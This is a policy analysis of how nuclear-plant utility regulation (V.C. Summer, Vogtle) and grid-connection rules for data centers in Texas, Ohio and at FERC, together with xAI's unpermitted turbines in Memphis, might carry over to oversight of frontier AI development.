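That would weaken the momentum Douglas described in one respect. Refusing to license Shoreham left a contaminated plant with no other use, and proposals to turn the site into a gas-fired power station or a ferry terminal had failed by 1996. If officials refused one AI model, the data center could still run others.

However, an AI developer's investment in its data center would give it much less reason to be careful than a utility's investment in a nuclear plant. The NRC staff could argue that utilities would be careful because an accident would destroy their own plant, as it did at Three Mile Island. A disaster caused by a model might leave every chip in the data center undamaged, although lawsuits or public anger could still ruin the developer.

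Staged operation carries over to AI better. The AEC let Fermi 1's operators raise the reactor's power in steps, and a developer can likewise give a new model to a few testers before offering it to millions of users. But a reactor is less dangerous at low power, whereas the testers use the same model weights that everyone would use later. If someone steals those weights during the first stage, limiting the number of official users no longer helps.

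A combined license for AI would let a developer know before building what its models must pass before release. That would answer the nuclear industry's 1954 complaint to Congress. However, someone would have to write the tests years in advance. Vogtle's criteria were a decade old when the NRC finished checking them, which was acceptable because the reactor was still the one described in the license. But if frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the largest training runs would grow 25-fold in the two years it takes to build a large data center.

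## Utility regulation: the abandoned V.C. Summer reactors

In many US states, a utility commission decides whether an electric company may charge its customers for a new reactor. The commission has no authority over radiation safety, which the NRC regulates, but it can follow the company's spending throughout construction. Commissions in South Carolina and Georgia used this power over two pairs of reactors of the same Westinghouse design. Two utilities abandoned the South Carolina pair, at the V.C. Summer site, in 2017. Georgia Power and its partners finished the Georgia pair, at Vogtle, after the state's commission overruled its own staff.

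### How a commission sets rates

An electric utility usually has a monopoly in its area, so a commission sets its prices. It works out how much the company needs to collect in a year:

revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

The rate base is the value of the company's plants, lines and other capital after depreciation. The allowed return is an average of the interest the company pays on its debt and the profit the commission permits on shareholders' money. If half of the capital is debt at 4 percent and half is shareholders' money at 10 percent, the allowed return is 7 percent, and a rate base of $10 billion brings in $700 million a year. Customers also pay for fuel, but the company normally makes no profit on it, so its profit depends on how much capital it has in the rate base.

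Commissions traditionally apply two tests before they let an asset into the rate base. Under the "used and useful" test, the asset must serve customers, which a half-built reactor does not. In a prudence review, the commission decides whether managers acted reasonably, given what they knew or should have known at the time. If they did not, the commission disallows the resulting costs and shareholders pay them, as Shoreham's did. The Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order Adopting Stipulation* (2023) describes a further "reasonableness" standard, which lets the commission exclude costs above a benchmark even if no manager made a bad decision.

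### The incentive to build too much

The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson found a flaw in this system in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962). If a company's allowed return is higher than its cost of capital, it gains from every extra dollar of capital, so it tends to use more capital than it would need to produce the same output at the lowest cost.

Suppose that capital costs a utility 7 percent a year, the commission allows 10 percent, and the utility can meet the same demand with either of two plants. Leaving out depreciation and taxes, the yearly figures are:

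| | Gas plant | Nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Fuel and other running costs | $100 million | $50 million |
| Real cost of capital, at 7 percent | $70 million | $140 million |
| Real total cost | $170 million | $190 million |
| What customers pay, at 10 percent | $200 million | $250 million |
| Profit above the cost of capital | $30 million | $60 million |

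The gas plant is cheaper, but the nuclear plant earns shareholders twice as much. If the commission allowed a return of exactly 7 percent, shareholders would gain nothing extra from either plant. Below 7 percent, they would rather build neither.

Economists who tested the theory on American power companies disagreed. Léon Courville's *Regulation and Efficiency in the Electric Utility Industry* (1974) found that power plants used too much capital, while William Boyes's *An Empirical Examination of the Averch-Johnson Effect* (1976) found no such bias. The tests are difficult because nobody can observe a company's true cost of capital. The theory assumes that prices adjust at once, but in practice they stay fixed between rate cases, so a company that cuts its costs keeps the savings for a while. The risk of a disallowance also discourages some spending. A law that reduced that risk would strengthen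 the incentive to overbuild.

### South Carolina's advance approval

Under the used and useful test, companies that build reactors may pay interest for a decade before they can charge customers for them. In 2007 South Carolina's legislature relieved builders of most of this risk. The House passed the bill by 104 votes to 6, and it became law without the governor's signature.

Under South Carolina's *Base Load Review Act* (2007), a company submitted a schedule and cost estimate for a new coal or nuclear plant. If the commission found the decision to build prudent, its order became a "final and binding determination" that the plant was used and useful and its costs were prudent. Nobody could reopen the question as long as construction kept to the schedule and estimate. The commission therefore had to treat an unbuilt plant as if it already served customers. Like the combined license for reactors,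 the law moved the main decision to the start of the project.

If the work fell behind, the company could ask for a new schedule and cost estimate, and the commission had to approve them if it found that imprudence had not caused the changes. The builder of a nuclear plant could also raise its rates up to once a year to cover the cost of capital on what it had spent so far. These increases took effect if the commission did not rule within four months. If the company abandoned the plant, it could still recover its costs from customers by proving that the decision to abandon was prudent.

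In return, the law gave the Office of Regulatory Staff, the state agency that represents the public in rate cases, full audit rights. The company had to send it quarterly reports and let it inspect the books and the construction site.

The case for charging customers early was reasonable. Paying interest as it falls due prevents it from compounding, and when Georgia passed a similar law, the approved cost of Georgia Power's share of Vogtle fell from $6.447 billion to $6.113 billion. But customers were now taking on investment risk without receiving a share of the profit.

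South Carolina Electric & Gas (SCE&G), a subsidiary of SCANA, used the law to build two reactors at V.C. Summer with Santee Cooper, a state-owned power company that the law did not cover. SCE&G's customers had nine rate increases between 2009 and 2017, including, according to the South Carolina Legislature, one every year from 2011 to 2016. COLAtoday's *V.C. Summer by the numbers* reports that these customers had paid $1.7 billion for the project by the time it was abandoned, and that it made up 18 percent of their bills. The law limited these charges to the cost of capital, so none of the $1.7 billion had paid off the construction cost itself.

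The Post and Courier, a Charleston newspaper, calculated that SCANA returned $529.2 million to its shareholders from the project between 2009 and 2017, in payments that grew as costs rose. This didn't require the commission to set an unusually generous return, because SCE&G earned a profit on the reactors while they were producing nothing. SCE&G and its shareholders therefore had little financial reason to ask early whether the project should stop.

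### The Bechtel report

In 2015 the owners had Bechtel, a large engineering company, examine the project. Bechtel's contract was with a law firm that represented the owners, and its *V.C. Summer Nuclear Generating Station Units 2 & 3 Project Assessment Report*, dated February 5, 2016, was strictly confidential. According to World Nuclear News' *US governor releases report on VC Summer flaws*, Bechtel's report described flawed construction plans, faulty designs, inadequate management and low worker morale.

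A 2015 draft of the report mentioned an assessment of the construction schedule, but the final version stated that it contained no such assessment, Utility Dive reported. The schedule mattered because each month of delay added interest and because federal tax credits were available only to reactors that opened by the end of 2020. The chief counsel of the Office of Regulatory Staff said that the company had withheld information from his office and the commission. The commission approved another rate increase in 2016. The public first saw the report in September 2017, when the governor's office released it over the objections of Santee Cooper's lawyers.

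SCANA's chief executive, Kevin Marsh, told legislators that the company kept the report private because it planned to use it in a lawsuit against its main contractor. The law firm's role fits that explanation. But the Office of Regulatory Staff argued that the owners had commissioned the report to find out what was wrong with the construction (Associated Press, 2018). Both could be true, and a regulator would have needed the report either way.

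ENR's *PSC Finds S.C. Utility Withheld Information About Failed Nuke Project* reports that the commission later found SCE&G had acted imprudently by not disclosing "material, and even potentially decisive, information". The commission applied this finding to all costs after March 12, 2015, and said the secrecy had effectively denied it the chance to decide whether the spending should continue.

Prosecutors concentrated on later events. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former SCANA CEO Sentenced to Two Years for Defrauding Ratepayers*, Marsh and others learned in late 2016 that the project was behind schedule and that up to $2.2 billion in tax credits were at risk, and they hid this from regulators to keep the project going. The department's *Fourth and Final V.C. Summer Executive Sentenced for Misconduct* lists four convictions. Marsh received two years in prison and Stephen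 Byrne, another SCANA executive, received fifteen months, both for conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud. Jeffrey Benjamin of Westinghouse, the main contractor, received a year and a day for causing SCANA to keep false records. His colleague Carl Churchman received six months of home detention for lying to federal investigators.

It is unclear whether the commission would have stopped the project if it had known about the Bechtel report. Bob Guild, a lawyer for the Sierra Club in South Carolina, thought a capable commission could have used the report to shut the project down, but that this one would probably have approved the increases anyway. Marsh said the regulatory staff already knew about some of the problems. The commission had approved every increase, so it had a motive to blame the company. Still, the law had left it few grounds other than imprudence for refusing a new schedule,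 and a report criticizing the owners' management was the evidence it would have needed.

### Who stopped the project, and who paid

In March 2017 Westinghouse went bankrupt and withdrew from its fixed-price contracts, so the owners could no longer expect it to absorb the overruns. SCE&G considered finishing only one reactor, but Santee Cooper was unwilling to continue with either. On July 31 the two companies announced that they were stopping construction, and about 5,100 construction workers lost their jobs.

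The project ended because Santee Cooper, one of its owners, withdrew. Santee Cooper had also raised its customers' rates five times for the reactors, but it had no shareholders who profited from a larger rate base. Averch and Johnson's theory would predict that such an owner is more willing to withdraw, although a single case proves little and Santee Cooper had also borrowed heavily for the project.

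The usual figure for spending on the reactors is $9 billion, and the Associated Press wrote "more than $9 billion". The owners' own figures, reported by Utility Dive, are higher, at $5.3 billion for SCE&G's share and $4.7 billion for Santee Cooper's, or $10 billion in total. The Justice Department called the site an "$11 billion nuclear ghost town". Finishing the reactors would have brought the total to more than $20 billion, according to BloombergQuint's *South Carolina May Spend 60 Years Paying for Nukes Never Built* (2017).

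SCE&G first asked to collect $4.9 billion from customers over 60 years. In December 2018 the commission let it collect a further $2.3 billion and allowed Dominion Energy, a Virginia utility, to take over SCANA, as Brown and Moore (2018) reported for the Post and Courier. Customers are paying the $2.3 billion over 20 years. In May 2026 the advocacy group SRS Watch (2026) put the charge at 5.22 percent of the monthly bill, or about $8.20 for an average customer, with thirteen years of payments left.

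The South Carolina General Assembly repealed the Base Load Review Act in June 2018 with *H. 4375* (2018). The House voted 109 to 4 and the Senate 37 to 2, according to SC Biz News. Almost as large a majority had voted for the act eleven years earlier. The new law also temporarily cut SCE&G's rates and, according to the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *Recap of South Carolina Energy Policy in 2018 Legislative Session*, defined prudence in a way that made the past increases harder to defend. The repeal prevented any future use of the act but could not recover money already spent on construction.

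### The attempt to finish the reactors

The abandoned reactors may still produce electricity. In January 2025 Santee Cooper invited companies to buy and finish them, and in October it chose Brookfield Asset Management, a large Canadian investor. The American Nuclear Society's *V.C. Summer update* (2025) reported that the two signed a memorandum of understanding that December. If Brookfield goes ahead, it will pay Santee Cooper $2.7 billion and give it a share in the reactors, with a target of 25 percent, according to World Nuclear News' *MoU marks next step in potential VC Summer sale*. Santee Cooper says it wants the reactors finished with private money, at no expense to customers or taxpayers.

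Brookfield has not committed to construction and can withdraw until it makes a final investment decision. Santee Cooper announced that Brookfield has completed the first set of milestones and is aiming to decide in the first quarter of 2028. Brookfield also does not face the pressure that the original owners felt, since it only has to compare the purchase price and the cost of the remaining work with what the finished reactors would earn.

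### Vogtle, where the regulators knew

Georgia's commission had much better information than South Carolina's. It reviewed the Vogtle project every six months, with its own engineers and accountants. The commission regulates only one of Vogtle's four owners, Georgia Power, which holds 45.7 percent. Georgia Power had expected to open the reactors in 2016 and 2017. After Westinghouse went bankrupt, the company proposed to continue construction and open them in November 2021 and November 2022. It asked the commission to accept a cost of $12.2 billion for its share, including financing. Utility Dive reported that the estimate for the whole project had risen from $14 billion to as much as $25 billion.

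The commission has one group of staff that argues for the public in its hearings and another that advises the commissioners. The advocates concluded that finishing the reactors was no longer economic, even counting only future costs. They calculated that Georgia Power could spend $8.9 billion, including $3.2 billion for financing, before customers would be worse off than if it canceled the project. They recommended that the commission either treat no spending above about $9 billion as reasonable or cancel the project. The advisers agreed with the limit in *Commissioner Advisory Staff Recommendations* (Sewell, Epps and colleagues, 2017). If the commissioners rejected the limit, the advisers recommended letting Georgia Power decide whether to cancel, with any costs above $9 billion at its own risk. Georgia Power had said that it and its partners would cancel the project if the commission imposed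 the advocates' conditions.

On December 21, 2017, the commission voted unanimously to continue, adopting a motion by one of its members, Tim Echols. In *Motion VCM 17*, Echols (2017) argued that both sides' calculations depended on forecasts of natural gas prices over the reactors' life of 60 to 80 years. He would not rely on such a forecast to justify "abandoning the nearly $5 billion we already have invested".

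Part of this argument is sound. Forecasts of gas prices that far ahead are poor, and a reactor protects customers if gas becomes expensive. But Echols counted the $5 billion twice. It was a sunk cost, and the staff's calculation already reflected the work it had bought, because finishing a half-built reactor costs less than building a new one. Even with that advantage, the staff found the project uneconomic.

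He also thought that canceling could be an "irreversible mistake", while a decision to continue could be reconsidered. But the money spent on continuing can't be recovered either, and the total grows between reviews. The Brookfield negotiations suggest that an abandoned reactor may be recoverable, although nobody knew this in 2017 and restarting would be expensive.

Echols tried to weaken the incentive that Averch and Johnson described. His motion cut the rate of return on shareholders' money that was used to set the construction charge. The rate fell from 10 percent to 8.7 percent in 2020 and about 5.3 percent in 2021, with further cuts for each month of delay. But the motion set no limit on the total cost. It approved $7.3 billion for construction instead of the $8.9 billion Georgia Power had requested, and nearly all of the difference was money the company had just received from Toshiba,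 Westinghouse's parent.

The two Vogtle reactors in Georgia opened in July 2023 and April 2024. Georgia Power spent $10.188 billion on construction, net of the Toshiba payment, about 40 percent more than the commission had approved in 2017. The commission let it charge customers for $7.562 billion, plus financing, and left shareholders with the other $2.6 billion. For all four owners, the total with financing was about $31 billion, or nearly $35 billion including what Toshiba paid. The costs went well past the staff's limit, though whether customers would have done better with gas plants depends on gas prices over the coming decades.

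A commission can end up in this position even if it ignores sunk costs completely. For example, suppose a plant will be worth $10 billion when finished, and engineers expect to build it for $8 billion. After $5 billion has been spent, they raise the estimate to $13 billion. Finishing now costs $8 billion for something worth $10 billion, so the commission rightly continues. After $10 billion, they raise the estimate to $17 billion. Finishing costs $7 billion, so the commission rightly continues again. Each decision was right, but the plant still costs $7 billion more than it is worth. Only a better estimate at the beginning, or an honest revision much sooner, would have prevented this, which is why the hidden schedule at V.C. Summer did so much damage.

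### What carries over to AI developers

No commission guarantees a frontier developer a return on its data centers. If the data centers stand idle, shareholders and lenders lose money, whereas SCANA's shareholders were earning a profit on unfinished reactors. AI investors should therefore be quicker to abandon a project that loses money. But high costs ended V.C. Summer, and investors would have no such reason to withdraw from a dangerous model that makes money.

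A utility commission also decides how much a company may charge, a power no AI regulator has. Even so, neither commission stopped its project. South Carolina's regulators had the legal right to see the company's books but did not get the most important information in time. An AI safety regulator with a right of inspection could have the same problem if a developer commissioned an outside evaluation through its lawyers and withheld the result. Requiring developers to hand over every such evaluation, including drafts, would be stronger than giving the regulator a right to ask. The threat of prison might also help, but in South Carolina the first prison sentence came in 2021, four years after the owners abandoned the reactors.

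Better disclosure would not have changed the outcome in Georgia, where the commissioners had their staff's analysis and voted against it. Georgia had also set a limit before construction by approving a cost. That might have made such a vote harder, but the commission kept accepting higher figures. A safety threshold for AI models would be open to the same pressure if the officials who enforced it could also raise it after a developer had spent the money.

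Utilities that build power plants and lines for data centers still earn an allowed return. If an AI company leaves early, the utility's other customers could be left paying for unused equipment, much as South Carolina customers are paying for the abandoned reactors. Partly for this reason, some states now require data centers to commit to long-term payments before a utility builds for them.

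## Grid connection: what Texas, Ohio and federal regulators can demand

Some states, including Ohio, now require data centers to commit to long-term payments before a utility builds for them. At other steps in connecting a large load to the grid, a utility or regulator can ask for information, impose a delay or refuse, and some can cut the power later.

### From application to power

AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus, publishes its connection procedure in its *Data Center Tariff* (a tariff is a utility's official list of prices and terms). A developer that wants 25 MW or more must own, lease or hold an option on a site, fill in an application and pay a study fee of $10,000 to $100,000, depending on the project's size.

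The utility then studies whether the grid can carry the load. Its engineers add the new demand to a computer model of the transmission system and simulate the failure of each line and transformer, first one at a time and then two in sequence. If a failure would overload other equipment or let the voltage drop too far, the grid needs upgrades before the customer can connect.

In a letter to its customers that November, AEP Ohio (2025) gave the results for the first 36 sites, where customers wanted a total of 13,023 MW. It could serve none of them before late 2031, when it expected a new high-voltage line from Indiana to open. About a third of the load also needed a second regional project that nobody had yet chosen, so AEP Ohio gave those customers a rough date of 2033.

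Developers had 60 days to sign two contracts. One requires the developer to repay the utility for local works if the developer cancels, and the other sets how much capacity the developer will pay for. AEP Ohio then reports the signed load to PJM Interconnection, the largest grid operator in the country, which plans the regional lines. Once everything is built, AEP Ohio switches on the power and the contract term begins. A developer commits six to eight years before it receives any electricity.

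Construction takes up almost all of that time. AEP Ohio closed applications on September 8, 2025, and had its study results 60 days later, so a faster review would hardly have changed the dates. The long wait gives developers a strong reason to generate their own power in the meantime, as xAI did in Memphis.

### Who decides what

Four kinds of body share these decisions. The division below applies in most of the country.

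| Body | Example | Main decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | AEP Ohio | Studies the local grid, builds local lines, signs the contract, connects and disconnects the customer |
| State utility commission | Public Utilities Commission of Ohio | Approves retail prices and contract terms |
| Grid operator | PJM | Plans regional lines, balances supply and demand, orders cuts in an emergency |
| Federal regulator | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Approves the rules and prices for sending power between states |

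In its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC claims exclusive authority over how grid operators and transmission owners study the effect of a large load on interstate lines. It recognizes that states decide who may sell electricity to a data center and on what terms, and that they control where and how the owner builds it. Texas is a partial exception, because federal law lets the state regulate wholesale power sales within its main grid.

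According to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*, energy commissions in some states also control where large users may connect to the grid, so in effect they can choose where data centers go.

### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas lawmakers passed *S.B. No. 6* in May 2025, by 31 votes to 0 in the Senate and 103 to 25 in the House. It covers new or expanded connections above 75 MW on the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). The state's utility commission writes the detailed rules and can lower the threshold.

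Several provisions address projects that may never be built. A developer can ask several utilities for power and then build at only one site, leaving the other utilities to plan for demand that never arrives. Under the new law, an applicant must disclose any similar request in Texas that could lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one. It must also prove that it controls the site, pay at least $100,000 for the first study and make a financial commitment toward new transmission lines, such as a deposit for each megawatt. An applicant that withdraws can get such a deposit back, less anything it owes.

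Large customers must also tell the utility about backup generators that could supply at least half of their demand. When power runs short and ERCOT has called on nearly all of the reserves available in its market, it can have the utility order these customers either to start their generators or to use less electricity. If the shortage continues, utilities disconnect customers (firm load shed) to keep the whole grid from collapsing. Large customers connected after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their power at that point, with exceptions for critical industrial sites and natural gas facilities. The law also adds a voluntary program, Utility Dive reported, in which ERCOT buys reductions in demand from customers of 75 MW or more, with at least a day's notice.

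Texas can cut grid power to a running data center, but only in an electricity emergency. An order to use backup generators doesn't have to interrupt the computers, since ERCOT only needs the site to stop drawing power from the grid. Even after a forced disconnection, a site with enough generators could keep training or running a model until its fuel ran out.

The commission has more discretion when a data center wants to draw its power directly from an existing power plant. ERCOT has 120 days to study the plan, and the commission then has 60 days to approve it, reject it or attach conditions "as necessary to maintain system reliability". If the commission misses its deadline, the plan counts as approved. Only the commission, ERCOT, the local utility and the companies making the deal may take part. A group worried about AI would therefore have no right to be heard, unlike the labor unions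 that were able to challenge the Fermi 1 reactor before the Atomic Energy Commission.

The information Texas collects would be somewhat useful to a safety regulator because it covers a site's location, size and backup power. But the law makes customers' details confidential, and a utility may share what it learns about duplicate requests only with the commission and ERCOT. An AI agency would therefore need its own legal power to obtain the information.

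### AEP Ohio's minimum payments

AEP Ohio ran out of transmission capacity in central Ohio and stopped signing contracts with new data centers there. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio ended that pause on July 9, 2025, when it ordered a special tariff for data centers. The commission adopted a settlement supported by AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart over one supported by Microsoft, Google, Amazon's data center company and an industry association (PUCO, 2025). The commission wanted to protect other customers from paying for lines that data centers had asked for and then underused.

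Under AEP Ohio's *Tariff Book* (2026), a new data center above 25 MW gets up to four years to build up its demand, followed by eight years at full contract capacity. A big customer must pay each month for at least 85 percent of the capacity it reserved, even if it uses less. During the build-up, the 85 percent applies to a smaller amount, which rises from half of the contract capacity to 90 percent of it in the fourth year.

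The customer owes these minimum charges even if it chooses to "curtail, reduce, suspend, or terminate service". It can leave after five of the eight full years if it pays 36 months of minimum charges. Three years would remain at that point, so leaving at the first opportunity saves nothing. The customer can also ask AEP Ohio to transfer up to a quarter of its capacity to another data center, provided neither company profits from the transfer.

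In September 2025 the utility's parent company, AEP (2025), put the total Ohio queue at 38 GW, of which developers had paid to have 13.0 GW studied. They eventually signed contracts for 5.6 GW, according to The Highland County Press' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff working, critics aren't buying it*, so about 85 percent of the queue had dropped out.

The tariff probably wasn't the only reason the queue shrank. Two-thirds of the queue dropped out when AEP Ohio asked for a study fee of at most $100,000 and proof of control over the land. That fee is tiny compared with the cost of a large data center, so many of these requests were probably never serious, although the developers also knew the new payment terms by then. The remaining developers learned, when they received their contracts, that they would wait until 2031 or 2033, and some may have left then because of the wait rather than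 the payments.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association (2026) objects instead that utilities profit from high demand forecasts, because their customers pay for lines that turn out to be unnecessary, and that AEP Ohio's tariff makes inflated forecasts more credible. Averch and Johnson described this incentive, and AEP's own figures give the complaint some support. In September 2025, before anyone had signed a contract under the tariff, AEP included 85 percent of the 13.0 GW, or 11.1 GW, in its load projections for PJM. The contracts that developers later signed come to 4.8 GW when calculated the same way.

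The tariff also came too late to cover most of the load. AEP Ohio had already signed contracts for 12,219 MW of data centers, more than twice as much as it signed afterward. Those customers keep their old contracts and pay for at least 60 percent of their contracted capacity. If the tariff had included a safety condition with the same exemption, the condition would not have applied to about two-thirds of the capacity under contract.

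### A 1,000-megawatt customer using half its capacity

Suppose a developer reserves 1,000 MW, finishes the four-year build-up and then never draws more than 500 MW. For a customer this large, the tariff's formula for the minimum it must pay for is 57.5 MW plus all reserved capacity above 75 MW, or 982.5 MW here. But the tariff caps the minimum at 85 percent of contract capacity, so the developer pays for 850 MW.

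A site this size would connect at high voltage, where the main charge set by demand is $6.74 a month for each kilowatt, to cover transmission. Leaving out electricity, which the customer buys separately, and various smaller charges, the bills are:

| | If billed for actual use | Under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Billed demand | 500 MW | 850 MW |
| Monthly charge | $3.4 million | $5.7 million |
| Yearly charge | $40.4 million | $68.7 million |

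The unused capacity costs the developer about $28 million a year. The minimum transmission charges total roughly $746 million over the full twelve years at today's rate. If service starts in late 2031, the payments run until late 2043. The developer must provide half of the total, $373 million, as collateral when it signs, unless it has both a strong credit rating and more than ten times that amount in cash. An established technology company may meet both conditions, but a newer one that builds with borrowed money probably won't.

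The rule that filters out speculative projects thus gives every remaining developer a fixed obligation to pay. A developer that voluntarily shut its whole site for six months because of a dangerous model would still owe AEP Ohio about $34 million. The clause on minimum charges covers voluntary shutdowns but doesn't mention government-ordered ones, so a safety regulator would want to settle in advance whether the charges apply to those too.

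For a frontier developer, though, $34 million is a small sum. The chips in the $40 billion site from the earlier example lose that much value in about two days. A minimum payment of this size is unlikely to determine whether a company releases a model, although contracts for the electricity itself could add far more.

The tariff may even make it easier for officials to stop a data center. Unlike with South Carolina's reactors, the developer's payments and collateral would cover much of the cost of an abandoned connection, so the state commission would have less reason to keep a site running for the sake of other customers. But the developer would bear more of the loss, so it would have slightly more reason to resist a shutdown.

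### The federal proceeding

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting large loads. According to FERC's *Docket No. RM26-4-000*, he proposed a 20 MW threshold and asked, among other things, whether grid operators could finish studies within 60 days for customers willing to reduce their use when asked, and whether large loads should pay the full cost of the upgrades they need. In April 2026, FERC promised in its *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026) to respond by June.

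On June 18 FERC ordered regional grid operators to show why their existing rules were still fair or explain how they would change them, rather than setting a single national rule. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that FERC's earlier national rules on connecting power plants led to lawsuits, and that orders to individual operators reduce that risk. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reported that the result fell short of what the Trump administration had wanted. But one commissioner, David LaCerte, warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find their own (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*, 2026).

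PJM expected its peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers responsible for 30 GW of that. In its order to PJM, FERC made a preliminary finding that PJM's rules were unfair because they did not clearly explain how PJM would study large loads within 60 to 90 days. FERC also wanted clearer information about the cost of upgrades, standard agreements that keep those costs from falling on other customers, and new kinds of service for data centers that can reduce their demand. It said it did not want to disrupt existing commercial arrangements, so here too the projects furthest along would largely escape new conditions.

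The June order cited as an example the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator whose new rules FERC had approved in January. Under those rules, large loads must send the operator real-time data on their power use, let it disconnect them remotely and normally limit changes in their demand to 20 MW a minute. Early in June, FERC had also approved an option for large loads to connect before the necessary upgrades are finished if they accept that the operator may interrupt their supply. This arrangement can last up to seven years.

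That option is the part of these rules most useful as a model for safety oversight. Delay is so expensive for developers that they are likely to accept strict conditions in return for an earlier connection. The Southwest Power Pool offers earlier connection in exchange for control over a site's electricity demand. A government with the legal authority could offer it in exchange for access for safety inspectors.

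FERC has also restricted what a grid operator can impose. In October 2026 it rejected most of PJM's plan for large loads. One part would have let PJM cut power to large loads that had not arranged matching new generation. FERC said this part intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

In November, the grid operators filed five sets of proposals with FERC (Patel 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM proposed to study large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review, while others focused on flexible demand, customers that bring their own generation, and clearer costs (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC had not yet ruled on the proposals at the beginning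 of December 2026.

### Whether these bodies may consider AI models

The Texas law, the Ohio tariff and FERC's order give grid regulators no authority over the models that a data center trains or runs. FERC acknowledges that it has only the powers Congress gave it, which concern the price, terms and fairness of electricity service. The Texas law requires the commission to support business development, avoid stranded infrastructure and keep the grid reliable. Ohio's commission describes its job as ensuring "adequate, safe and reliable utility services at fair prices", where "safe" refers to the utility service.

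A regulator that delayed a connection because of an AI model would probably lose in court. Two data centers with the same pattern of demand affect the grid equally, whatever their computers are doing, so a regulator would struggle to justify treating them differently. FERC found signs of discrimination even in PJM's plan, which concerned the supply of electricity. AEP Ohio also says it has to serve everyone because it is a regulated utility.

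Two provisions in AEP Ohio's tariff book come closer to what a safety regulator would need. One applies to mobile data centers, portable facilities that may, for example, mine cryptocurrency. Before receiving power, their owners must swear that they have no ties to a foreign adversary, as federal regulations define the term. AEP Ohio can disconnect them immediately if it believes in good faith that they lied. This condition concerns who the customer is and has little to do with its effect on the grid. A model's safety is harder to swear to than a company's ownership, because someone would have to test the model to find out whether it is dangerous.

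The other provision applies to all customers. Where a town has its own inspection laws, AEP Ohio can withhold power from a new building until it has evidence that the owner has complied, and it can suspend service later if the town finds a violation. An AI law could divide the work the same way, with a specialized agency examining the models and the utility only checking for a certificate. That would answer the objection that electricity regulators know nothing about AI.

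Legislators would have to pass such a law, and few have shown interest in regulating models through data centers. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, counted about 473 data center bills in state and federal legislatures in 2026. Almost 90 percent tried to address or investigate problems with data centers, or at least showed less enthusiasm for them. Many activists oppose data centers partly because they dislike AI itself, but Bernard found that this concern was "almost entirely absent" from the state bills. In Congress, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez does link data centers to AI safety laws, but through a ban on construction.

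A utility that checked the certificate only once, before connecting the site, would miss every model trained later. To cover those models, it would need to be able to disconnect a running site. That would also shut down every harmless model and cut off unrelated customers there, and the developer could still run the dangerous model elsewhere.

A state that imposed a safety condition alone could lose data centers to other states. The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) argues that AEP Ohio's payment terms already create this risk. A safety condition could also bring the state into conflict with the federal government. The Trump administration wants Congress to override state AI laws. According to The Regulatory Review, a December 2025 executive order said that the override should not affect state laws on data centers. But the order also told agencies to identify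 funding they could withhold from states with "onerous AI laws", without repeating the exemption. A rule that made a data center's electricity depend on the safety of its models could easily count as an AI law.

Even a nationwide rule would miss any data center that runs entirely on its own gas turbines, because a utility can't disconnect a site it doesn't supply.

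## xAI in Memphis: building before the permits were settled

xAI, which develops the Grok models, avoided the long wait for a grid connection by running its own gas turbines in and around Memphis, Tennessee. (Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in early 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI.) That left air-quality officials as the main people who could hold up its electricity. In Memphis, and then in neighboring Southaven, Mississippi, they let the turbines run without a permit.

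### The first site

In March 2024 an xAI subsidiary leased a site beside Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood in southwest Memphis. xAI says it built its first data center there, Colossus 1, in 122 days. By August 2024, 16 turbines with a capacity of about 105 MW were powering it, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) in its lawsuit against xAI over the later Southaven plant. By the end of March 2025 there were 35 turbines with a capacity of 421 MW.

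xAI's subsidiary had not applied for an air permit before it started the first 16 turbines. The Shelby County Health Department, which regulates air pollution in Memphis, treated the turbines as temporary equipment that needed no permit if it stayed in one place for less than 364 days. Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, said in spring 2025 that only 15 turbines were running, but thermal images taken for the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit law firm, showed heat coming from 33.

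On July 2, 2025, the health department gave the subsidiary a permit for 15 turbines with a capacity of 247 MW, valid until January 2027. The permit limits the turbines' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which form smog, to 87 tons a year. The NAACP and a local group appealed. In December the county's air pollution board voted 6 to 1 to dismiss the appeal as moot, according to *Primary documents*, an online timeline of the dispute. By then Colossus 1, whose capacity Anthropic now uses, had been running for more than a year.

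### Sixty-nine turbines on trailers

xAI bought the site for Colossus 2 in March 2025. The data center is in Memphis, just north of the state line, but its power plant is about a mile away in Southaven. Shelby County therefore had no say over the second set of turbines. That decision belonged to the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality.

An xAI vice president emailed the department on July 25, 2025, to say that the company believed it could run turbines there without permits. The department agreed four days later. It counted the turbines as "mobile" sources of pollution, like vehicles, provided that they stayed on their trailers and left within twelve months. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) lists the date on which each one arrived, which gives these totals:

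| Date | Temporary turbines at Southaven |
|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | 18 |
| Early January 2026 | 27 |
| April 14, 2026, when the NAACP sued | 37 |
| End of May 2026 | 58 |
| July 15, 2026 | 69 |

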